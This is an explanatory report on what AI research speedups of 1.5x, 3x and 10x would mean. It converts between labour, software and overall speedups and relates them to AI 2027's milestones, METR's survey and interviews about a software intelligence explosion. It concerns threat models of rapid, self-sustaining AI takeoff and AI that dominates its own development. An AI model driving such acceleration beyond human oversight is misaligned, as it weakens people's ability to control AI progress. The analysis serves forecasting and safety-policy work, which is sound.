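# What AI research speedups of 1.5x, 3x and 10x would signify under published takeoff models

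## What an AI research speedup measures

An AI research speedup is the factor by which AI systems accelerate the work of building better AI systems. Developers of large AI models now use those models to write code, run experiments and analyse the results, and the speedup measures their combined effect. At 3x, a year of work yields what would otherwise have taken three years. The speedup draws attention because it could create a feedback loop in which better AI makes research faster and faster research produces better AI sooner. Progress might then accelerate into what forecasters call takeoff, the period in which AI goes from speeding up AI research to far exceeding human ability.

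Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses a number of this kind as a formal threshold in its safety policy. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect its AI capabilities improving twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. AI's automation of research, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs, must also be a plausible cause.

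The meaning of a threshold such as 3x depends on what is being sped up and what it is compared with. People use "speedup" for at least three different quantities, so under ordinary assumptions one company could truthfully report a speedup of 10x, about 3x or about 2x in the same month.

Forecasters mostly use the speedup to judge how far away certain milestones are. One is the automation of all coding. For this milestone, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario AI 2027, uses the superhuman coder (SC), an AI that does any coding task in AI research as well as the best human coder, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) instead uses the automated coder (AC), which arrives when the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.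 Another milestone is the automation of all research, which also includes choosing experiments and interpreting them. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) does the whole job of the best human AI researcher, faster and in many copies, and full research automation is the point at which AI can do every task in AI research without human labour. A third is self-sustaining feedback, or a software intelligence explosion, in which AI drives accelerating progress by improving its own software while computing power stays fixed.

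### Computing power and software

AI models improve partly because developers train them with more computing power ("compute") and partly because of software progress. Software progress means getting more out of each unit of compute through better algorithms, training methods and data. The research group Epoch AI suspects that data accounts for most of it. Researchers measure software progress by the compute it saves. For example, if a new method matches last year's capability with a quarter of the training compute, software has become four times as efficient.

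Effective compute, a common measure of AI progress, is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. A developer that trains with four times as much compute as a year ago, using methods that are four times as efficient, has sixteen times the effective compute. That is four doublings, two from compute and two from better methods. Forecasters are counting in doublings when they attribute half of AI progress to software.

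A 3x software speedup triples the rate at which software efficiency doubles, not the efficiency itself. If efficiency normally doubles twice a year, the speedup makes it double six times a year, and the yearly gain goes from 4x to 64x.

Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute about half of current AI progress to training compute, which leaves about half for software. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the same split for the period since 2020. Both estimates are uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gathers three estimates of the yearly gain in software efficiency, all near 3x or 4x. Epoch AI's best guess, which covers all stages of training, is about 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. If training compute grew fourfold a year (a rate chosen only for illustration), that interval would put software's share of progress anywhere between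 a third and nearly three-quarters.

Software and compute gains are also harder to separate than a simple product suggests, because some software improvements help mainly at large scale. Epoch AI cites experiments in which the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as compute-efficient as an older design in very small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs thirty times larger. Part of the apparent software gain in such a case depends on having more compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this but expects the distortion to be small, guessing that AI companies measure their software progress every few months rather than over many years of compute growth.

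### What software progress is made from

Researchers also need computing power before the final training run begins, to run the code they write to test their ideas. This is called experiment compute, as distinct from the training compute that goes into the finished model. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes researchers and experiment compute as dependent on each other, because researchers need the compute to find out which of their ideas work, and without researchers there is nothing worth running on it.

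The time experiments take to run is the main reason a large gain in researchers' productivity can speed up research only modestly. In interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, AI researchers considered a future with abundant AI labour, and most named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. One said a backlog of tasks was already waiting for computing power.

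Coding is only part of AI research. Someone also has to decide which experiment should get computing power next and interpret the results of the last one, a skill known as research taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that a superhuman coder would speed up coding about 100x, but they forecast a software speedup of only 5x.

### Three speedups and their baselines

**Labour uplift** is how many times faster people would have to work, without AI, to match what they do with it. Cotra compares a 10x uplift to a time warp in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside. This differs from having ten times as many staff, because more people get in each other's way and have to wait for each other's results. Coding uplift, the speedup AI gives to software engineers, is a narrower measure that leaves out the rest of a researcher's job.

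**Software speedup** is how many times faster algorithms improve with AI help than without it. AI 2027 calls it the AI R&D progress multiplier. Kokotajlo and Lifland define it by imagining a leading company working with and without AI from after 2024. If the company would need five weeks without that AI to match the algorithmic progress of one week with it, the software speedup is 5x. In both cases, the company's computing power must stay nearly constant (the largest training run can grow by 1%). In the case without AI, researchers can still experiment on AI models and use them to generate training data, but they can't use them to choose the experiments or write the code for them.

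**Overall speedup** is how many times faster AI capabilities improve because of AI, counting growth in computing power as well as in software. It is the closest of the three measures to the progress outsiders see when new models come out, and Anthropic's threshold uses it. It is normally the smallest of the three, because AI that helps with research does not immediately lead to more data centres.

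All three definitions compare the real world with one in which researchers have no AI help. A company could observe that second world only by taking AI away from its researchers for months, so the estimates come from surveys, models and judgement. Measurements usually compare with something that did happen, so the speedup figures don't all mean the same thing.

Researchers usually use an earlier period as the baseline instead. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, did this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Forethought measures future software progress against the pace of 2020 to 2024 in its model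 of how far a software intelligence explosion could go.

The ratio of current to past research pace can overstate or understate AI's contribution. If the company also hired more people or bought computers faster than before, the ratio is too high, because those changes raise it too. It is too low if researchers were already getting help from AI in the earlier period. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates METR's estimate of the acceleration from METR's guess that perhaps 80% of it is due to AI. Anthropic's threshold addresses the same problem by combining a past rate with a condition about the cause.

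An older AI model can serve as the baseline too. The pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants one of two Claude models and gave them eight hours of active working time to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model. Participants with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight. This 1.8x labour speedup is relative to people who already had a capable assistant. The pilot did not directly measure how fast either group would have been without one, and it covered only one task.

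### From one speedup to another

With two assumptions, any of the three quantities converts into the others. Take the overall speedup first, and let software supply half of the doublings in effective compute. AI multiplies the pace of the software half and leaves the growth of training compute as it was:

overall speedup = ½ × software speedup + ½

If software accounts for half of AI progress and growth in training compute accounts for the other half, which does not speed up, a software speedup of 1.5x becomes 1.25x overall, 3x becomes 2x, and 10x becomes 5.5x. An overall speedup of 1.5x therefore needs a software speedup of 2x, 3x needs 5x, and 10x needs 19x. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* converts a 10x software speedup into 5x overall instead of 5.5x because it assumes that training compute has stopped growing and so adds nothing.

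To bring in labour takes an assumption about how researchers and experiments combine. Economists often use a Cobb-Douglas function for such cases, which raises each input to a power and multiplies the results. If labour and experiment compute count equally, both powers are one half:

pace of software progress = labour^½ × experiment compute^½

Quadrupling both labour and experiment compute makes progress four times as fast, but quadrupling labour alone makes it only twice as fast, because progress scales with the square root of labour. If experiment compute stays on its old path, the labour uplift must therefore be the square of the software speedup: 2.25x for a software speedup of 1.5x, 9x for 3x and 100x for 10x.

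The table applies both rules to each number in turn, depending on which quantity it describes.

| Reported figure | Labour uplift | Software speedup | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour uplift of 1.5x | 1.5x | 1.2x | 1.1x |
| Labour uplift of 3x | 3x | 1.7x | 1.4x |
| Labour uplift of 10x | 10x | 3.2x | 2.1x |
| Software speedup of 1.5x | 2.25x | 1.5x | 1.25x |
| Software speedup of 3x | 9x | 3x | 2x |
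| Software speedup of 10x | 100x | 10x | 5.5x |
| Overall speedup of 1.5x | 4x | 2x | 1.5x |
| Overall speedup of 3x | 25x | 5x | 3x |
| Overall speedup of 10x | 361x | 19x | 10x |

The two measures differ most at 10x. A 10x labour uplift roughly doubles the pace of AI progress, while a 10x overall speedup would require researchers to work as if they were 361 times faster. A warning threshold of "10x" with no further definition could refer to either.

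A different software share changes these figures but not their order. If software supplies two-thirds of progress instead of half, a 3x software speedup gives 2.3x overall and a 10x software speedup gives 7x. An overall speedup of 3x then needs a software speedup of only 4x, which requires a labour uplift of 16x instead of the 25x in the table. Cotra's estimate that doubling overall progress takes a software speedup of about 2.5x to 3x is consistent with a software share between one-half and two-thirds.

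The required labour uplift is the square of the software speedup only under particular assumptions. Tadepalli uses a version of the function from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that gives labour a power of 0.55 and compute 0.45. This lowers the labour uplift behind a 10x software speedup from 100x to about 66x. Tadepalli also questions whether experiment compute would stay on its old path, since a company has good reason to buy more compute for its researchers when they become more productive. Under the square rule, doubling experiment compute relative to its old path would reduce the labour uplift needed for a 3x software speedup from 9x to 4.5x. A more basic doubt is whether the Cobb-Douglas form is right, since it assumes that enough labour can always make up for scarce compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats Cobb-Douglas as the middle case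 of a wider family of functions. If labour and compute substitute for each other less easily than Cobb-Douglas assumes, extra labour can speed up software progress only up to a limit.

Even where the assumptions hold, each row of the table describes only a single moment, because ideas get harder to find as progress continues. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) applies the standard economic model of research to AI. In this model, the better the software already is, the more research it takes to improve it by another 10%. For example, if each doubling of efficiency took as much research as all the work before it, a team of constant size that needed one year for one doubling would need two years for the next and four for the one after.

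AI companies have so far avoided such a slowdown by hiring more people and buying more computers every year. But if AI speeds up software progress by 3x, researchers use up the easier ideas three times as fast, while the human workforce grows no faster than before. A labour uplift of 9x is enough to start this faster pace but not to sustain it, so Cotra estimates that a lasting acceleration requires a larger uplift than the squaring rule alone implies. Without extra computing power, the uplift has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. Whether better software can produce that rise by itself depends on the returns to software research, which modellers write as r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

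## The AI 2027 milestones and their speedup estimates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how a fictional company, OpenBrain, goes from AI coding assistants to superintelligence by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland's takeoff forecast gives a software speedup for each of four milestones along the way. These speedups come mostly from expert judgement. The two forecasters listed the ways AI could help research, guessed how much each would help, and used small polls where they had them.

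### Four milestones

Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that a company has a superhuman coder in March 2027 and ask how long the remaining milestones would take if training compute stopped growing. To meet their definition of a superhuman coder, the company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has researchers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best coder. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard for the best researcher's entire job.

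The two later milestones use the gap between a company's median researcher and its best one as a unit of measurement. A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) exceeds the best human by twice that gap. Superintelligence means a similar lead over the best human professionals at every cognitive task.

| Milestone | Software speedup | Projected date (80% interval) | Human-only work to the next milestone (80% interval) |
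|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5x | March 2027 (assumed) | 15% chance of none, otherwise 4 years (1.5 to 10) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25x | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | 19 years (2.3 to 380) |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250x | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) |
| Superintelligence | 2,000x | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | |

The last column gives the time human researchers would need without AI help and with a fixed supply of computing power. For the step from coder to researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland see a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder can already do the whole research job. Otherwise, the missing skills might require new training environments, which would take people about two years to build, or about five if the training also needed more computing power than the coder's training did. The skills might also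 require a scientific advance, which the two again guess would take about five years.

Kokotajlo and Lifland calculate the 19 years from growth in cumulative research. They suppose that AI reaches the level of a median company researcher after about ten years' worth of research at the 2025 pace, and that human researchers would need five more years to bring it to the level of a superhuman researcher. Those five years increase cumulative research by 50%, from 10 years to 15. Closing two more gaps of the same size requires two more 50% increases, from 15 years to about 34, which takes another 19 years.

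To turn human-only years into dates, AI 2027 lets the speedup rise exponentially from one milestone's value to the next. Four years of human work would take 0.8 years at a constant 5x and 0.16 years at a constant 25x. With the speedup rising from 5x to 25x, the simulation gives a median of 0.3 years. Four professional forecasters from FutureSearch, asked for a second opinion, expected 0.55 years.

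Each step in the table needs about five times as much human work as the one before, but the median calendar time does not grow. The medians are 0.3 years from coder to researcher, 0.3 years from researcher to superintelligent researcher, and 0.16 years for the last step. The speedup rises at least as fast as the work does, which is a software intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo and Lifland calculate that their median case corresponds to returns to software research, r, of about 4, counted in doublings of the value of AI's research labour. Any value above 1 means progress accelerates. They give Davidson's estimate at the time as 1.2 and attribute the difference mainly to new abilities. They think Davidson's method undercounts these because it mostly measures how much less compute newer software needs to match old performance.

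### From 100x coding to a 5x software speedup

Because experiments are the slow part of research, the 5x figure is an estimate of how much more a company could get out of its computing power if coding were nearly free.

The largest gain comes from moving computing power to wherever it is most useful. A company that today gave its best team all of its chips instead of a fifth would make that team only about 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would sit idle or do less important work while the team wrote code. A team with superhuman coders could start its next experiment almost as soon as the last one finished, so it might go nearly five times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that this would speed up research as a whole by 1.5x to 3x. Running smaller experiments where possible and wasting less computing power each add 1.2x to 2x. AI could reduce waste by looking for bugs before a run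 and stopping it as soon as the result was clear. More elaborate experiments, which test several variables at once, add 1.1x to 1.5x. However, copies of one AI share the same blind spots, which could slow research by up to a fifth.

These guesses multiply to 5.8x, with a 90% interval from 3.4x to 10x. The interval is fairly narrow because errors in separate guesses partly cancel out, but only if they are independent. If the forecasters were too optimistic about one use of abundant coding labor, they may well have been too optimistic about all of them. The low ends of the five ranges multiply to 1.9x and the high ends to 18x.

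Kokotajlo and Lifland settled on a 5x speedup for the superhuman coder and called it just a guess. They saw reason to go higher because a superhuman coder would also help somewhat with choosing experiments and could build better training environments. Their main reason to go lower was that the same method gave an implausible estimate for the next milestone.

### Three estimates behind 25x

AI 2027 first estimated the superhuman AI researcher's speedup by listing further gains on top of the coder's 5x. These included 2x to 8x from having far more AI labour to decide what to try, and 1.5x to 5x from that labour being better at it. The product was 417x, with a 90% interval from 130x to 1,900x. AI 2027 set this estimate aside because it felt too high, and relied instead on two estimates based on polls and interviews.

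This also weakens the 5x estimate, which rests on the same kind of multiplication and is not supported by a poll. Forethought's interviews with AI researchers give another reason for caution. When Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied the interviewees' estimates for separate improvements, such as experiments without bugs, the result averaged about 14x, but the same people's direct estimates of the pace of progress averaged about 5x. The comparison is loose because the separate estimates covered the experimental part of a project, while the direct ones covered AI progress as a whole.

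The poll-based estimate begins with a company whose existing staff work 30 times as fast. Their computing power stays the same, so they have a thirtieth as much for each hour of thinking. In a Slack poll, six AI safety researchers estimated how fast they would work with a tenth of their computing power, and the median answer was 60% of their normal speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40%, because research at leading companies depends more on computing power, and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth. Multiplying 30 by 22% gives a speedup of about 7x, although their formula gives 26%, or nearly 8x. With the original 60%, this step would have given about 14x and the final estimate would have doubled.

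Kokotajlo and Lifland then added 3x for having 30 times as many workers, which was their own guess, and 2.5x for making every worker as good as the company's best. The 2.5x came from a survey of eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The friends' median estimate was that research would go 6.25x faster at a company where everyone matched the best employee than at one where everyone matched the median. A real company lies between those two, so Kokotajlo and Lifland took the square root. They then applied a deduction for shared blind spots, which removes about half in the middle of its range, and arrived at 26x, with a 90% interval from 8x to 139x.

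The third estimate uses Forethought's March 2024 interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them how much faster AI capabilities would improve if 30 AI copies replaced each person at their company, each with that person's skills and working 30 times as fast. In this scenario, the computing power for experiments and training would keep growing at its usual rate.

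One researcher expected three years of progress to take two years, a speedup of 1.5x. Another expected it to take one year, or 3x, and a third expected it to take less than four months, or 10x. The highest answer was 60 years of progress in three years, or 20x. Some answers also depended on how far ahead people looked. For example, the researcher who gave 10x for the first three years of progress expected only about 3x over ten years' worth.

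These are overall speedups for a company in which AI already does all the work, so 1.5x, 3x and 10x were each one researcher's estimate of what full research automation would bring, at least at the skill level of existing staff. The estimates differ partly because the researchers disagree about how much waste could be removed. One thought better allocation of people and chips could speed up a project 10x to 100x, while another said allocation "doesn't matter very much". Forethought found the five researchers through its professional contacts and thinks they best represent those who expect fairly fast progress.

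Kokotajlo and Lifland took the average answer of about 5x, doubled it to turn an overall speedup into a software speedup, and multiplied by 2.5 because superhuman researchers match the best employee rather than the typical one. This gave 24x, with a 90% interval from 5x to 112x.

The closeness of the two estimates, 24x and 26x, surprised the forecasters, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because both include the same 2.5x figure from the same eight friends. The interview-based estimate also omits the deduction for shared blind spots, although it too replaces a varied staff with copies of its best members. That deduction would lower it to about 12x.

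For the last two milestones, AI 2027 extrapolates from its poll of friends to beyond the human range. Respondents estimated that, counting only research taste, a company staffed by its best researchers would have a 3.25x advantage over one staffed by its median researchers. Applying that factor twice gives about 10x, which raises the speedup from 25x to 250x. For superintelligence, a rougher guess multiplies this by another 8x, to 2,000x.

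### The speedups in the scenario

AI 2027 gives these speedups dates and describes what AI can do at each.

| Date in the scenario | Software speedup | AI at OpenBrain |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5x | Agent-1 solves well-specified coding problems very quickly but is bad at even simple long tasks |
| January 2027 | 2x, then 3x | The latest Agent-1 doubles the pace. Agent-2 triples it, with engineering skill close to the best humans' and research taste at the company's 25th percentile |
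| March 2027 | 4x | Agent-3 is a superhuman coder |
| June 2027 | 10x | Copies of Agent-3 do most of the research, while the best humans still contribute taste and planning |
| August 2027 | 25x | AI dominates AI research |
| September 2027 | 50x | Each copy of Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human |

The superhuman coder brings a 4x speedup here, compared with 5x in the forecast. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues call the 4x an uncertain best guess and convert it to roughly 2x overall. Such differences come partly from how the team worked. Lifland explained on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*) that the takeoff forecast helped the team space the milestones but otherwise mainly set out their reasoning, because moving events in a finished story took a lot of work.

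At a 10x speedup, OpenBrain has not fully automated its research. Removing the remaining humans would halve its speed, so the AI alone could sustain only about 5x. A company that reported 10x in this scenario would still depend on its best people, even though the AI had often already tested their ideas.

### Where 1.5x, 3x and 10x fall

In the scenario, a 1.5x software speedup comes about a year before the superhuman coder, and a 3x speedup comes two months before it. At 1.5x, AI is a useful assistant that needs close supervision. In a companion forecast, the estimated speedup was 1.03x to 1.3x in 2025, and 1.05x to 1.6x once AI matched the best human coders on RE-Bench, a set of self-contained AI research tasks. A company could therefore reach 1.5x with AI that does well on self-contained tasks but cannot take over an engineer's job. At 3x, AI does most of the engineering and researchers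 manage teams of AIs.

A 10x speedup falls between AI 2027's superhuman coder (5x) and superhuman researcher (25x). AI 2027 interpolates exponentially between milestones, so 10x is 43% of the way from the first to the second (log(10/5) / log(25/5) = 0.43). Under its median estimates, the superhuman researcher is then about two months away, and the feedback loop is already running.

Where 10x falls between the superhuman coder and the superhuman researcher depends on the 25x estimate for the researcher. If the speedup from the researcher were only 12x, the interview-based estimate once blind spots are included, 10x would be about 80% of the way from the coder to the researcher. If it were 50x, roughly the unadjusted Slack poll estimate, 10x would be only 30% of the way. The 5x estimate for the coder is also uncertain, with a 90% interval of 3.4x to 10x. Since 3x is just below that interval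 and 10x is at its upper end, a company that measured a 10x software speedup might have automated only its coding.

All three speedups imply more advanced AI if they measure overall progress rather than software progress alone. An overall speedup of 1.5x (2x in software) comes before the superhuman coder, 3x (5x in software) corresponds to the superhuman coder, and 10x (19x in software) is more than 80% of the way to the superhuman researcher.

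### Would the unautomated work hold research back?

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, holds that the parts of a process that stay slow limit the speedup of the whole. If a tenth of the work in AI research stayed at human speed, research could go at most ten times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland had heard this objection before publishing, and replied that research is more than a fixed list of tasks. Suppose coding experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI does not speed it up. The law would cap the speedup at 2x. But if AI chose much better experiments, each round of coding would yield more, and progress could more than double.

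Steve Newman found this too simple in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025). AI development also includes collecting data, designing evaluations and managing training runs, and doing one of these better does not always make up for slowness in another. Newman added that choosing better experiments is an advanced skill that AI will probably acquire well after coding. The forecasters' example therefore helps least at the superhuman coder milestone, where the speedups are lowest.

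In the comments on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Ryan Greenblatt answered that the milestones exclude the problem by definition, because a superhuman AI researcher beats the best humans at every research task, including any that would otherwise hold up the rest. Newman accepted this in *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* and withdrew the objection as first stated. But AI may take longer to reach milestones that demand such broad ability, and much of Newman's doubt shifted to how soon it would reach them.

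Greenblatt's answer works for speedups of 25x and above. It does not settle the range that contains 1.5x, 3x and 10x, because a superhuman coder by definition covers only engineering. Greenblatt granted that uneven abilities matter at that stage but doubted they would change the result much. In *When Decades Become Days*, a later essay on the blog Second Thoughts, Newman argued that a 5x speedup would require AI to automate much more than 80% of AI research or to bring some other advantage, such as better research taste.

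Kokotajlo and Lifland's 5x depends on a different advantage, which is that a company can get several times as much out of the same chips when coding takes little effort. Greenblatt also thought the real dispute was about computing power, and guessed that much better taste and perfect implementation could make experiments more than 100 times as useful. Forethought's interviewees were divided on this. Two of the five expected gains of only 5% and 20% from better prioritisation of chips and staff, which is close to the largest factor behind the 5x. Using those figures instead of 1.5x to 3x lowers the superhuman coder's speedup from 5.8x to about 3x. A measured software speedup of 3x would then mean that AI had already taken over the coding.

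### Guesswork and the scenario's record

Newman also objected that the forecast strings together many intuitive leaps, each dependent on the one before, so confidence in the result should be much lower than in any single step. Kokotajlo and Lifland largely agree. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement, which they consider unavoidable because there is too little evidence to extrapolate from. They also list uncertainty about the speedups among the things they had no time to model. The forecast's date ranges were therefore calculated as if 5x, 25x and the other speedups were exact, and would be wider if they included that uncertainty.

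Judgement of this kind can still support some conclusions. The argument that coding will speed up far more than research does not depend on any particular guess. Neither does the expectation that AI will master coding before research taste, since it is easier to check that a program works than that a research idea is good. But answers from eight friends, six Slack users and five interviewees cannot establish whether a superhuman coder would speed up AI research by 3x or 10x. The evidence behind the forecast is also too imprecise to support a threshold that relies on the difference between 4x and 6x.

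The scenario's near-term predictions are easier to check. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared them with events and found in February 2026 that progress on quantitative measures was about 65% of the predicted pace. A preliminary update in July raised this to about 75%. By mid-2025, the best model had scored 74.5% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of AI on real software problems, compared with a predicted 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

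At 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff it places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in training compute and staff.

They also graded the software speedup as behind schedule, based on revised estimates rather than measurements. They had concluded that AI helped less in early 2025 than they first believed. Their new estimate for the end of 2025 was about as high as their original one for the start of the scenario, so 1.5x in early 2026 looked premature. Benchmarks and revenue can show whether AI is arriving on schedule, but they can't test the 5x or 25x estimates of how much faster research will go once a superhuman coder or researcher exists.

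## Survey forecasts of a threefold acceleration

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the speedup at each of several milestones. In a pilot study published in August 2025, METR, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, instead described an overall speedup of 3x and asked 18 forecasters how likely it was.

Eight of the 18 participants were experts, people who had done technical research in machine learning or had forecast AI progress before. One held a doctorate in computer science, and METR warns that the group does not represent AI experts in general. The other ten were superforecasters, generalists with outstanding records in a forecasting tournament or on the platform Good Judgment Open.

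### What had to happen

Participants estimated the probability that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. At that pace, a year's worth of the earlier progress would take four months. For illustration, if effective compute doubled four times a year in the earlier period, it doubled 24 times in total, and matching that in two years would take 12 doublings a year.

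METR measured growth in effective compute by comparing an older model with a newer one. The growth factor is how much more compute developers would have needed to match the newer model using the older model's algorithms, with about three months to adapt them to the larger scale. Because no single benchmark can compare models that far apart, METR left the comparison to an imaginary panel of experts, who would weigh the models' economic value. Some participants' written explanations suggested that they still understood the terms differently.

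This is an overall speedup, whatever its cause. METR introduces it as acceleration from automated research, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the answers as evidence that experts disagree about research automation. But a surge in chip purchases would also count, as would a new training method discovered without AI. If AI were the only cause, with software supplying half of progress and training compute growing as before, a threefold overall speedup would require a software speedup of 5x, not 3x. If training compute grew at twice its old pace, a 4x software speedup would be enough.

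The 2018 to 2024 baseline makes the event easier to reach without AI's help. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, mainly in programming and mathematics. These fields suit reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, because computers can check answers automatically. Gains from better training methods count towards the 3x even if people did all the research behind them.

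The deadline makes the forecast event harder to achieve, because a two-year period that ends before 2029 has to begin by the start of 2027, and progress has to average 3x over that period. If AI progress ran at 2x in 2027, it would need to reach 4x in 2028. A company could therefore measure a 3x speedup in mid-2028 and cross a warning threshold set at 3x without the forecast event occurring.

### The forecasts

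The median expert gave the event a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Both groups thought growth in physical computing power was unlikely to accelerate much, but they had more confidence in post-training, the work developers do on a model after its main training run. Their forecasts therefore seem to depend mostly on faster software progress.

These numbers do not show what participants thought would cause the acceleration. Someone who expects AI to take over research and someone who expects people to find a better training method could both give a probability of 20%. METR partly addressed this by asking for new probabilities under several assumptions about what AI could do.

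The superforecasters' median rose from 8% to 18% when they assumed that AI did better than human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. The experts' median barely moved, from 20% to 20.5%. Neither group thought it would mean much if AI beat people on RE-Bench's day-long tasks, partly because many participants already expected that by 2027. One participant pointed out that the benchmark leaves out novelty and open-ended planning, which might matter most for speeding up research.

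Another scenario assumed that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers. Under this assumption, the experts in the pilot considered a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

METR concludes that seeing how AI performs on month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement between the groups. The medians converge, but only because the superforecasters changed their forecasts. The experts may have already expected AI to pass such a test, or doubted that passing it would speed up research much. Eight answers are too few to tell, since their median is the midpoint between the fourth and the fifth. METR calls some of the results fragile because participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude on several questions.

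METR's scenarios also assumed that AI would reach these abilities by 2027. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites tentative extrapolations in which AI can carry out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. AI would manage month-long projects somewhat earlier, but an acceleration that began in 2028 would be too late to count under METR's question.

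### Consequences for society

The experts and superforecasters disagreed more about what a threefold acceleration would do to the world than about whether it would happen. METR asked about four extreme outcomes that would signal very rapid growth or instability, including world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. Before assuming any acceleration, the median expert gave each outcome more than an 18% chance, while the median superforecaster gave each less than 0.5%.

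Experts and superforecasters both raised their estimates when METR told them to assume a 3x acceleration, and the gap between the two groups remained even at 10x. Their estimates rose by similar proportions, but from very different starting levels. For illustration, a doubling would take an expert from 18% to 36% and a superforecaster from 0.5% to 1%.

The experts generally took a 3x acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived, and expected it to transform energy use. The superforecasters were split on whether 3x implied AGI. They also doubted that energy use would change so much, because physical limits and human intervention would hinder the change. Confirming a 3x acceleration would therefore have done little to resolve the two groups' disagreement about the danger from AI.

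### What AI researchers expect from automation

Interviews show researchers' reasoning better than surveys do. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics.

They agreed most about the order of events. Seventeen described AI that first becomes very good at coding and then gradually takes on research of its own. Fifteen distinguished carrying out research from coming up with ideas, and often expected ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already produce ideas in bulk.

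Interviewees agreed less on whether current methods would get AI that far. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026), a later essay on the interviews, counts 12 of the 21 who gave a clear answer as expecting existing trends to continue until AI can match human AI researchers. Sixteen of the 25 voiced some scepticism about the feedback loop, although only two clearly dismissed it. Eleven mentioned computing power as a possible limit and five mentioned data.

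Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automation, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The interviewees' competing explanations were that company researchers have watched progress beat expectations from the inside, that people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, and that the companies have reason to exaggerate to investors. The interviews cannot show how much each factor contributed. The counts also cannot be generalized to the whole profession, because only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and ten of those 25 came through personal contacts and recommendations.

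Few interviewees put a number on the speedup. One suggested watching for AI that gives researchers a 10x uplift. If this means a 10x uplift in labour, it would only about double overall progress, so this milestone would come before METR's 3x.

Forethought's five interviewees estimated how much a fully automated company would speed up progress. The middle estimate was five years of progress in 18 months, or 3.3x overall. By that estimate, METR's 3x is close to the most that full automation would bring if the AIs were as skilled as existing staff. AI 2027 associates a 3x speedup with the superhuman coder, before most of the acceleration occurs.

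Larger groups have been less specific. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which says the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. It adds that the resulting acceleration is hard to predict exactly. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, based on an expert workshop in July 2025, similarly concludes that the evidence, including existing benchmarks, is insufficient for forecasting how automation will unfold.

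### Forecasts and the events of 2026

Forecasters have often underestimated AI progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between them and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty, neither of which a median shows on its own.

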